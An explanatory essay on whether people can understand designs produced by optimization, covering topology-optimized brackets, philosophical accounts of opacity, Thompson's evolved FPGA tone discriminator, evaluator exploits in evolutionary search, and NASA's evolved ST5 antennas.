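# Can people understand the designs that optimization produces, and does human review of them still work?

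## What does it mean for a design to be opaque to the people who build it?

Design optimization uses a search procedure, almost always a computer program, to find a design that scores well on a stated goal. Engineers apply it to wings, antennas, structural parts and chip layouts, and chemists use related methods to propose new molecules. People decide what the design is for and how to score it. The program then proposes a candidate, scores it, changes it and scores it again, sometimes many thousands of times. The result may perform better than anything a skilled designer would have drawn, and it may also have a form that nobody on the project can explain. A design is *opaque* when the people responsible for it know its form completely but cannot explain how it works.

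Engineering has long relied on people checking one another's drawings, and a checker who cannot see why a part should hold has lost the usual grounds for approving it. How much this matters depends on what people fail to understand, because a machine-made design can be opaque in several different ways.

### How an optimizer shapes a bracket

In *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning describe conventional design as a loop in which engineers analyse a design, judge whether it is good enough and, if not, change it using intuition, experience or side studies. In optimization, an algorithm makes the changes, so someone has to express the task in numbers. The *design variables* are the quantities the algorithm may alter (for a plain rectangular wing, its span and its width from front to back). The *objective* is a single number, such as weight, used to judge which of two designs is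 better. The *constraints* are conditions a design must meet to be acceptable. The *evaluator* is the simulation, measurement or test that scores each candidate. The *optimizer* is the procedure that picks the next candidate, whether by evolutionary search, gradient following, reinforcement learning or a method that includes a language model.

Engineers translate the *specification*, the written statement of what the finished design must and must not do, into an objective and constraints, and requirements can be lost in the translation. Martins and Ning mention an engineer who minimizes weight without setting a lower limit on thickness. The search then moves to negative thicknesses, because those give negative weight.

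General Electric once set a design challenge for a metal bracket that bolts to a jet engine at four points and carries a load at a fifth. *DeepJEB* (2024), a collection of synthetic brackets with simulated stresses, uses the challenge's loads: 35.6 kilonewtons vertically (about the weight of 3.6 tonnes), 37.8 horizontally, 42.3 at 42 degrees from the vertical, and a twist of 565 newton-metres. Its brackets measure at most about 186 by 112 by 66 millimetres.

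Suppose an engineer gives this task to a *topology optimization* program, which computes where in a given space to put material so that a part is as stiff or as light as possible. The program divides the block into small cells and assigns each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). With cells one millimetre on a side, a block of that size has about 1.4 million of them, and therefore 1.4 million design variables. *From Concept to Manufacturing* (2023) gives a standard form of the problem:

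minimize c(x) = FᵀU(x), subject to vᵀx < v̄

Here x is the list of densities, F the forces, U the displacements they cause, v the volumes of the cells and v̄ the limit on material. The *compliance*, c, is the forces multiplied by the displacements, so a low value means a stiff part. The evaluator is a finite-element solver, which finds U from K(x)U = F, where K(x) is the stiffness of the current arrangement of material. After each solve, the optimizer shifts a little material towards the cells where it adds the most stiffness, and the solver runs again. With several loads, the optimizer can minimize a weighted sum of the compliances. A million cells is no longer a large problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, ran trials with up to 73.7 million.

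The optimization ends with a branching shape of ribs and struts, although the formula has no term for ribs. A rib is a place where many neighbouring cells happened to finish solid. Nobody decided to put it there, so there is no designer's reason for a colleague to look up later.

### The search, the design and its behaviour

People can fail to understand the search that found the bracket, the bracket itself, or how the bracket will behave in an engine.

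The search is the sequence of candidates and corrections. Its rules may be short and public, but nobody follows the sequence itself, which consists of repeated solves over more than a million cells. *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) argues that researchers similarly cannot foresee what kind of solution neural network training, which is also an optimization, will settle on, and understand its properties only afterwards. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that opacity often does not matter, because an opaque model can direct scientists to a promising hypothesis that they then justify with their own checks. By the same reasoning, an engineer can put the bracket in a testing machine without knowing how the search arrived at it. This argument holds as far as the later check is independent of the search. If the acceptance check uses the same simulation that evaluated the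 candidates, an error in the simulation affects both the search and the check.

A design is opaque to the people who build it when they can know its exact shape but not the reasons for it. The computer file for a bracket specifies every surface but doesn't explain why the surfaces are shaped that way. Evolved antennas, which are bent wires shaped by a simulated process of mutation and selection, are the classic example. An engineer can measure the wire to a fraction of a millimetre and still not know why it bends where it does.

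Behaviour is what the built object does in use, including under conditions that the evaluator left out. The engine heats the bracket and shakes it through millions of cycles, but a static load case includes neither heat nor vibration. Hand-drawn parts have this problem too. The three kinds of ignorance can occur separately. A laboratory may have thoroughly recorded the behaviour of a bracket whose shape no one can explain, and a bracket with an easily understood shape may crack in service from a cause that nobody thought to simulate.

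### Four grades of understanding

People can also understand the design itself to different degrees. They may be able to describe the bracket, predict what it will do under a given load, explain what each feature does, or change it safely.

A design's computer file already describes its shape, and predicting how the design will perform has become easy. *DeepJEB++* (Yoo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) started from 380 hand-designed brackets, used image-generating models to produce new shapes, and ended with 15,360 brackets, each with its mass, stress and displacement. An automatic pipeline found the bolt holes and the loaded surface on every bracket and ran the simulations without manual work, so these figures, whatever their accuracy, could be obtained without anyone understanding any of the brackets.

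Explanation is harder. An engineer may know the stress at every point of the bracket and still be unable to say which rib can be removed. The stress map describes the bracket with all its ribs in place, and removing one redirects the load and changes the stress everywhere. A rib that carries little stress under the vertical load may keep the part from twisting, or it may be a leftover that the optimizer never removed. The engineer can find out by deleting the rib in the model and solving again, but a bracket with twenty ribs requires twenty such solves, testing every pair takes 190 more, and there are over a million possible combinations. Martins and Ning describe less drastic methods, such as varying a dimension and watching the objective, or computing which constraint limits the design. These show what drives the result, but the effect of a small change in a rib's thickness is a poor guide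 to the effect of removing the rib.

To change the bracket safely, a person must also know what the requirements were for. Suppose a new bolt pattern moves one hole by five millimetres. Somebody has to know whether the hole's old position was essential or merely convenient, and a machine-readable specification may not help. Yang and Wang's specification, for example, records where a load acts but not why. The engineer can always enter the new hole and run the optimizer again, but the second bracket may share few ribs with the first, in which case the tests and the workshop's experience with the old one no longer apply.

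Software engineers also face this problem. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) uses its title phrase for the gap between code and its maintainer's understanding of it, and warns that engineers can overrate their grasp of machine-written code because it runs and looks right. The evidence it cites is indirect. Experienced developers believed that AI assistance had sped them up when it had slowed them down, but the paper notes that this finding concerns their judgment of speed, not their comprehension.

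Some people think the difficulty is overstated. Ryan McClelland, an engineer who designs optimized spacecraft parts at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, says in NASA's article *NASA Turns to AI to Design Mission Hardware* (2023) that the parts look "somewhat alien and weird" but that "once you see them in function, it really makes sense." This is one designer's impression of his own parts. It is also easier to make sense of a shape after seeing it work than to predict which of its members could be removed.

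### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers of science developed much of this vocabulary for computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether X is justified in trusting the result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

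The bracket's search fits the stronger definition well. The bracket itself mostly fits the weaker one, if we extend that definition from processes to objects. An engineer who cannot say today what a rib does might be able to after a week of deleting ribs and solving again, so this kind of opacity depends on the time, money and training available.

Whether a design is opaque depends on the person, even when its logic is entirely open. *DUCTILE* (2026), a study of engineering analysis in product development, reports that engineers call rule-based design tools black boxes, although every rule is explicit, because the chains of rules are too long for them to trace. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list other sources of opacity from earlier literature, including a user's lack of technical training and a company's secrecy. Secrecy is the obstacle for a fabricator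 who never receives the load cases, and no advance in explanation methods would remove it.

Several philosophers find Humphreys's definition too narrow, including Beisbart (2021), who says the same of a later elaboration of it in *Opacity thought through*. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that someone with unlimited patience could trace a computation step by step and still not understand how the steps together produce the result. She divides transparency into three forms. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, or high-level rules, that a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

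Her examples show that having one form does not guarantee the others. Climate models accumulate local software fixes that no theory motivates, until even their developers cannot state the overall rules. Two widely used cosmology packages contained coding errors that scientists found only by comparing the packages' outputs. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, and reading the code would not reveal this. For the bracket, the three forms are knowing the general way it carries load, knowing what each rib contributes, and knowing this particular copy, with its own pores and scratches, in its own engine. The parallel is loose, since a bracket does not execute rules, but it separates questions that we combine when we ask whether we understand the bracket.

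### Who has to know what

The *implementers* of a design are the people who review, fabricate, install and operate it. Different implementers need different knowledge, and few need all four grades.

| Implementer | Decision | What the decision requires for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accept or reject | Whether the specification matches what the engine needs, and what shows that the bracket meets it |
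| Fabricator | How to make it | Exact geometry, alloy, tolerances, the thinnest member |
| Installer | How to fit it | Orientation, bolt tightness, room for hands and tools |
| Operator or maintainer | When to inspect, repair or replace | Permitted loads, where a crack would start, which repairs are safe |

Only the maintainer's row regularly reaches the fourth grade, and maintainers usually stand furthest from the people who ran the optimizer.

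Reviewers have a greater need to know what a part is for as software takes over setting up the optimization. *TO-Master* (2026) is a language-model agent that prepares topology optimizations from plain requests. For a bracket with two load cases, it displays the supports and loads and waits for the user to confirm them before it solves. Yang and Wang show why this step is useful. Giving a language agent geometry tools raised the number of written briefs it handled correctly from 37 to 44 out of 50, but it also raised the number of wrong specifications that the agent delivered as finished. These passed the automatic rule checks. Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the answers themselves, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The mechanism is clear, though, because a solver converges just as readily when the problem is specified wrongly.

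### Comprehension, test and proof

A reviewer can accept a design on any of three grounds. *Review by comprehension* means accepting it because a competent person understands why it will work. For an ordinary bracket, the reviewer follows the load from the lug to the bolts and checks the critical thicknesses by hand. This requires the third grade of understanding, at least for the features that matter.

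*Review by test* means accepting a design because built or simulated copies behaved as required. Reviewers only need to be able to predict how the design will behave under the tested conditions. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a language-model system that designed the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine. At each stage, a proposal had to pass checks using physics solvers and codified limits before it could go forward. The China Classification Society, which certifies marine structures, then granted the design Approval in Principle, an early verdict that falls short of full certification. The approval doesn't establish whether the society's engineers could also explain the design's form.

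*Review by proof*, or formal verification, means accepting a design because a checked mathematical argument shows that it meets its specification. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that a transparent proof-checker can give people mathematical knowledge even when the machine that wrote the proof is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey. Digital circuits are well suited to formal verification, but a proof about the bracket could cover only a mathematical model of the metal. The certificate in Yang and Wang's system is weaker than a proof. It confirms that the solver met its numerical tolerances and respected the limits on material, and they state that it is not approval for manufacture.

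Doboszewski and Elder argue that tests can sometimes replace comprehension altogether, because people trusted microscopes for their track record before they could explain them. An opaque method can earn trust in the same way, they argue, where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Creel argues for transparency because often no second procedure exists to confirm a computed result, and then people need to be able to look inside to catch an error. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, since both arguments make the need to understand a given design depend on whether an independent check exists.

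Working engineers tend to combine understanding with analysis when they review a design. At Goddard, a designer marks the connecting surfaces and the spaces to keep clear, and the software generates the rest of the structure in an hour or two. McClelland then looks for members that are too thin, which he says the algorithm sometimes produces, before the design goes through NASA's standard stress analysis. His check relies on some understanding of the structure, and it can catch a fault in a shape that the reviewer could not fully explain.

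## Why does optimization produce designs that people cannot follow?

An engineer who designs a circuit on paper has to understand it well enough to predict what it will do. An optimizer needs only a score for each candidate, so it can find a design that scores well but that nobody can follow. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from *evolutionary search*, in which a program keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes (mutations) and scores the copies. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, studied circuits that Thompson had evolved on a real chip and tried to work out how they functioned.

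### One score for the whole design

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) explains why conventional designers have to limit the ways in which the parts of a system can affect one another. Without such limits, a person designing a circuit would need to consider, at every stage, the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, which nobody can do. Designers therefore break the system into pieces small enough to understand, give each piece a job, restrict the interactions between the pieces until they understand those too, and repeat the process at the next level up.

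An optimizer receives one score for the complete design. A candidate in which one component does parts of three jobs scores as well as an equivalent candidate with three separate components that each do one job, and it scores better if the sharing saves material. The search does not favour modules unless the people running it add a pressure towards them. Thompson added no such pressure, and he was not surprised that his circuit had no modules.

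People usually explain a machine by naming its parts and what they do. Thompson and Layzell (1999) point out in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* that many people regard this as the essence of understanding, but that an evolved system may not have parts that can be described this way. Similarly, an engineer who asks what one rib of an optimized bracket is for assumes that the rib has its own function, which may not be true.

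### A space mostly without precedents

A small metal pattern drawn on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each either metal or empty, can take 2^256 forms, or about 10^77. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 10^60 years to score them all. Thompson's circuits had 1,800 binary settings, which allow about 10^542 combinations, and his search scored at most 250,000 of them.

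Human designers face the same space of possible designs as an optimizer, so the size of the space does not by itself make a design obscure. They stay in a small part of it, among patterns that have names, theories and a track record. Thompson and colleagues (1999) hypothesize in *Explorations in design space* that conventional electronic design is limited to constrained regions of the space, so most of the possibilities are never considered. There is no particular reason for an evolutionary search that starts from random candidates to end up in those regions.

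A search is more likely to find a design that fills a large part of the search space, even if another design is easier to explain. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the control settings of two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the well-known solution, which is easier to explain, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers smoothly to the light. Many of the evolved robots travelled in spinning loops instead, and some drove backwards towards the light. Watson and Ficici found that settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, whereas the well-known solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds,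 and the spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

### A history without reasons

No designer reasoned out the features of an evolved design. An optimizer can record every candidate and its score, but the record contains only what changed and how much the score moved.

Optimization can also leave parts in a design that do nothing, because a mutation that neither helps nor harms can survive for thousands of generations. People cannot tell which parts these are by looking at the design. In Thompson's final circuit, 68 of the 100 cells turned out to be unnecessary.

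### Any effect that changes the score

Human designers use the effects they know about and try to suppress the rest. An optimizer keeps whatever raises the score, regardless of how it works. The resulting design may depend on an error in the program if it is evaluated in simulation, or on physical effects that designers normally ignore if it is evaluated on real hardware.

Thompson wanted to see what a search would do with that physics, so he scored every candidate on a working chip. He used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array. This type of chip is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by loading a string of bits. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the 64-by-64 grid. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

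The task is easy for a circuit with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. One tone repeats every millisecond and the other every tenth of a millisecond, while a signal passes through a cell in under five nanoseconds. The hundred cells therefore had to distinguish between intervals roughly a hundred thousand times longer than the delay through a single cell. Many people thought this was impossible.

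The population consisted of 50 circuits. The equipment loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

score = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz bursts) |

where i is the summed voltage for one burst and k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit scores well if its average output differs between the tones, and the absolute value means that either tone may produce the high output. The constants are almost equal (1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973), but the small difference between them matters. When Thompson set both to 1, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a little credit, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the search could not get past them. He adjusted the constants until copying scored zero.

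In the first generation, the best circuit gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one copied its input. By generation 1,100 it handled the 1 kilohertz tone almost perfectly, but that behaviour had disappeared by generation 1,400, and the output at generation 2,550 took a form that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are built from transistors that normally switch fully on or fully off, but nothing in the experiment required them to, and the evolving circuits used them as analogue components. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one, after a run of two to three weeks.

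Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He removed from the diagram every cell and wire with no connected path to the output, which left about half of it. Next, a program chose cells at random, froze their outputs at a constant value and kept them frozen if the score did not fall. Some cells each made a difference too small for this method to detect, but freezing all of them together did noticeable harm. For those, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He found that 32 cells were necessary, including a few with no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these, at the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these few cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

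The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during evolution, centred on a chip temperature of about 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. This working range is wider than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they say that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored full performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

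### How much Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Layzell worked out how the circuit tells the tones apart, except for one central step. They redrew the circuit as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, which fell into three groups. While the input is high, the gates in the first two groups settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds. The third group is a feedback loop that holds the output steady. The output changes only immediately after the input falls. The circuit therefore responds to the length of a single high pulse, which is 500 microseconds for a 1 kilohertz wave and 50 microseconds for a 10 kilohertz wave. Its output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end.

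During the pulse, though, the circuit appears to do nothing. Its power consumption returned to the resting level, probes on the internal loops found no activity, and neither did a detector that Thompson and Layzell designed to catch very brief signals. When the input falls, the first group begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and the other two groups turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well and reproduced it in simulation. Their explanation also gives the unconnected cells a fairly ordinary role. These cells all lie on or beside the path that carries signals out of the first group, where delays are critical, and changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as freezing the cells.

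The researchers never established how the idle circuit retains the length of the pulse. They guessed that some *parasitic capacitance*, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to hold a little charge, slowly fills or empties while the input is high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The record of the run did not settle the question either, because the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor. The mutations between them included changes to where a cell took an input that its function did not use.

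The partial explanation still helped Thompson and Layzell judge whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with loops like these might run correctly for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, and a test of a few seconds would not reveal the fault. Because every high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to the same logic state, they concluded that such long-term faults were highly unlikely. They recommend asking precise questions like this about an evolved design, since there may be no answer to what each part is for.

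### Scoring under varied conditions

The circuit depended on one chip because every candidate was tested on that chip, in the same room, so exploiting a quirk of its silicon did not lower a circuit's score. In his 1996 paper, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding circuits that worked on all of them. He warned that this might not succeed, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

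Thompson (1998) returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the equipment he devised, the "Evolvatron", which exposed the circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they were evolving. To check whether the underlying problem persists in newer chips, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter also loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model in the same room. It ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent.

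Varied scoring makes a design more dependable without making it easier to understand. A circuit that works on ten chips cannot rely on the peculiarities of one, but it can still rely on any property that all ten share, including one that nobody has noticed. Jon Bird, also at Sussex, and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that constraining the search to conventional circuits would make the results more transparent, but would also give up whatever advantage unconventional designs have. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but conceded that a designer of genius might prove him wrong.

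### An oscillator that received radio

Bird and Layzell report an experiment in which the evaluator rewarded something that nobody had intended. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without a capacitor, the component that normally sets the timing. He evolved the connections on a board of programmable switches. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so when he rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was noise, and gave more credit as the frequency became steadier and closer to the target.

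Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. An oscilloscope showed that some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. Their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency jumped about. They appear to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals stayed stable long enough to earn the circuits a good score over the two milliseconds of sampling. The circuit board's tracks, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial.

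Whether such a circuit counts as a failure depends on the specification. It fails as an oscillator because its signal comes from someone else's computer. Bird and Layzell, who were interested in how new sense organs evolve, considered it a success because the search had produced a radio receiver that no one had specified.

The real oscillators were almost as hard to explain. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate. Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

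### Strange but sound, or only a gap in the evaluator?

An optimizer *exploits its evaluator* when a design scores well because of an error or omission in the scoring, without doing what people wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the search and suspected the simulator. Some programs braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded those landings as the gentlest.

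In the same collection, an evolved system of lenses performed twice as well as two families of designs that another kind of optimizer had identified as probably the best. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The evaluator worked correctly, but the requirements set no limit on thickness, presumably because nobody who works with lenses would think of making one that thick.

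Other results that looked just as suspicious were sound. Babak Hodjat used evolution to produce a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The winning set seemed to have too few rules, and the experimenters assumed that the scoring had a bug. They expected the set to fail when they tested it on every possible input, but it passed them all. The order in which the software evaluated the rules supplied part of the logic. Another experiment varied the share of time that each foot of a simulated six-legged robot spent on the ground, and searched for the fastest gait in each case. The researchers thought the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

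Feldt and Hodjat's team each suspected a result because it was too good for the difficulty of the problem, but only Feldt was right. The score cannot separate sound designs from exploits, because exploits also score highly. Unfamiliar form does not separate them either, since the same process produces both, and both can be far from anything an expert has seen. Rejecting whatever looked wrong would have caught the 20-metre lens, but it would also have thrown out Hodjat's rules. In each case people found out whether the design was sound with a check that did not depend on the score, such as running every input, inspecting the force calculation or reading the thickness of the lens.

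Many evolved designs fall between a plain exploit and a sound solution. Thompson's circuit separated the tones on one chip, within a certain range of temperatures. Hodjat's rules would probably fail on software that evaluated them in a different order. Such a design is acceptable only if the specification guarantees the conditions it relies on, and specifications often do not mention them. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator whose score depended only on how many times per second the voltage rose past a threshold. The best circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, the inverse of the expected waveform, and the count strayed from the target by up to 100 pulses a second. The inverted waveform would not affect a device that only counts pulses, but the irregular timing would make the circuit useless as a clock.

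## Do engineers understand evolved antennas and AI-designed radio and photonic chips?

Thompson and Layzell never finished explaining their evolved circuit, partly because it relied on an electrical effect they could not identify. Antennas and the metal patterns on radio chips seldom pose that problem. Maxwell's equations describe how electric currents and electromagnetic waves produce one another, and engineers have long had software that solves them for a given shape. The people who built the devices in this section knew the physics and every dimension, and could compute a device's performance before making it, but they often could not explain why it had the shape it did.

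### Known equations, unexplained shapes

A common way to simulate a wire antenna, the method of moments, cuts the wire into short segments and finds the current in each by solving

Z I = V

Here V lists the voltages applied to the segments, I lists the currents, and each entry of Z gives the effect of the current in one segment on the voltage in another. The signal the antenna sends in any direction is the sum of the contributions from all the segments.

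As with the ribs of the bracket, an engineer who knows what each segment contributes cannot tell from that what a particular bend is for, because bending one segment changes the current in all the others.

Designers who work by hand avoid this problem by choosing shapes whose currents they can picture in advance. For example, on a straight wire that stands a quarter of a wavelength tall on a metal plate, the current falls smoothly from the base to zero at the tip, and this determines the pattern of the signal.

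### What NASA asked for and how the search worked

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Under the original plan, they would orbit at up to about 35,000 kilometres and communicate with a dish 34 metres wide. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for the antenna. It had to weigh under 165 grams, fit in a cylinder 15.24 centimetres tall and wide, transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209 megahertz.

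The antenna also had to meet requirements for gain and standing wave ratio. *Gain* compares the signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that spreads the same power evenly. It had to be at least 0 dBic, meaning the signal was at least as strong as the ideal antenna's, at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees off the antenna's axis. (The "c" stands for circular polarization, in which the wave's electric field rotates as it travels.) The *standing wave ratio* indicates how much of the signal reflects from the antenna back into the cable. At a ratio of 1 nothing reflects, and at 1.5 about 4 per cent of the power does. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. Lohn and colleagues call the combination of wide coverage and wide bandwidth challenging.

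Based on earlier experience with wire antennas, the team decided to give the antenna four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The search designed one arm, and the program copied it three times. The team ran two evolutionary algorithms on the problem separately.

The first algorithm allowed the antenna's arms to branch. Each candidate was a small program of drawing commands, such as "go forward this far, laying wire of this thickness" and "turn by this angle", and a fork in the program made a fork in the wire. The population held 200 candidates. The second algorithm did not allow branches. It described each arm by the coordinates of its bends, so an arm of four segments needed 12 numbers. Its population held 50 candidates.

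For the branching version, the score to be minimized was

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor multiplies the two standing wave ratios together after adjusting them. A receiving ratio v above 1.25 counts as v + 2(v − 1.25), so a ratio of 1.4, which already satisfies the requirement, counts as 1.7. This pushes the search toward designs well inside the limit. Lowering a ratio below 1.1 does not improve the score further. For the second factor, the program samples the gain every 5 degrees and adds 0.1 for each decibel below 0.5 dBic in each direction. The requirement is 0 dBic, and the extra half decibel allows for errors in the simulation. The third factor increases by 0.1 for each direction where the gain is not above zero. A direction at −1.5 dBic would add 0.2 to the second factor and 0.1 to the third.

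The non-branching algorithm used a simpler score, which added up the squares of all shortfalls from 3 dBic at the two frequencies and left out the standing wave ratio.

Lohn and colleagues also made their evaluator account for some manufacturing errors. They scored each branching antenna design several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. A design that worked only when made perfectly would therefore score badly. The antennas that evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies, which the team had not aimed for.

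The program simulated each antenna as if it stood on an endless metal plate, because the satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. The team then re-analysed the designs on a plate with the shape and size of the satellite's top. In a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, Lohn said that the first design run took about 10 hours and that the team "told the computer program what performance the antenna should have."

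### The evolved antenna against the hand-made one

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured the branching one, called ST5-3-10, in a radio-proof test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its measured standing wave ratios were slightly above the limits. The team blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they had corrected it. That explanation is plausible, but when Lohn and colleagues described the antenna as fully compliant in 2003, they were relying on a prediction for the standing wave requirement.

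The evolved program that drew ST5-3-10 was also far longer than the antenna's shape required. Two turns are enough to point the next wire in any direction, but the program contained runs of up to a dozen turns. Anyone looking for the antenna's logic in the program would have been reading mostly redundant instructions.

The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which held the contract for the mission's antennas, had designed a *quadrifilar helix*, four wires wound together in a spiral, by conventional means. Lohn and colleagues estimated that the evolved antenna, ST5-3-10, took three person-months of work and the helix took five. The evolved antenna also didn't need the phasing circuit that a helix uses to feed its wires at the right moments. But it was slightly difficult to make without machines for forming and soldering the wire.

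The evidence on which antenna performed better is less clear than later accounts suggest. In 2004 Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the work for an award for computer-made results that rival human ones. In the entry's summary, they call the evolved antennas comparable to the contractor's, but in their argument for the award they add that the contractor's antenna failed the mission requirements while theirs met them. In the abstract of a later journal article, Hornby, Lohn and Linden write that both evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's helix.

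The 2003 paper shows how all of this can be true. Besides the strict requirement, the mission had issued a "desired" pattern with more gain low in the sky, up to 4 dBic at 90 degrees. The contractor worked towards the desired pattern, and the mission managers accepted its helix even though it missed part of the strict requirement. The branching algorithm's score left out the desired pattern and was based mainly on the strict requirement. Each antenna did well on the target its designers had chosen, and the managers' decision to accept the helix shows that the written specification was not quite what they wanted.

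### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the first evolved antenna was going through flight-qualification tests, a change of launch arrangements put the satellites into a much lower orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues wrote after the launch that the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic from straight overhead down to 40 degrees. The team understood that the four-armed design could not provide this because its symmetry leaves a *null*, a direction with no signal, directly overhead.

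Suppose the horizontal parts of one arm produce an overhead field pointing in the direction (a, b). The other arms are the same shape turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so their fields are (−b, a), (−a, −b) and (b, −a), and the four add up to zero. The vertical parts of the wires radiate nothing straight up. This holds for any arm shape, so it rules out every four-armed antenna the search could have found, however well the antenna scored otherwise.

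This is a real explanation, and it saved the team from a hopeless search. They switched to a single arm and dropped branches, which they had found hard to build to the required precision. The satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions a minute, so an antenna that was stronger on one side than another could make the signal flutter. The new score therefore penalized variation in gain around each circle of constant elevation. It also set a separate gain target for each elevation, and on the transmitting frequency a shortfall at 70 degrees counted ten times as much as one near the overhead direction.

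The engineers used their knowledge only to define the class of shapes and the score. The search then produced a bent wire, ST5-33-142-7, less than a month after the requirements changed. Linden and colleagues say many of their evolved antennas have unusual structures, and Lohn and colleagues had earlier written that expert designers would probably not produce anything like ST5-3-10. Neither paper explains what any individual bend does.

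NASA accepted the evolved antennas on the basis of measurements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA notice, reports that the team built and tested prototypes of two new antennas and that the mission approved one. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that ST5-33-142-7 met the revised requirements, and technicians built and installed flight-qualified copies. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, each carrying one evolved antenna, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Linden and colleagues report that the spacecraft operated successfully throughout the mission, which lasted about three months.

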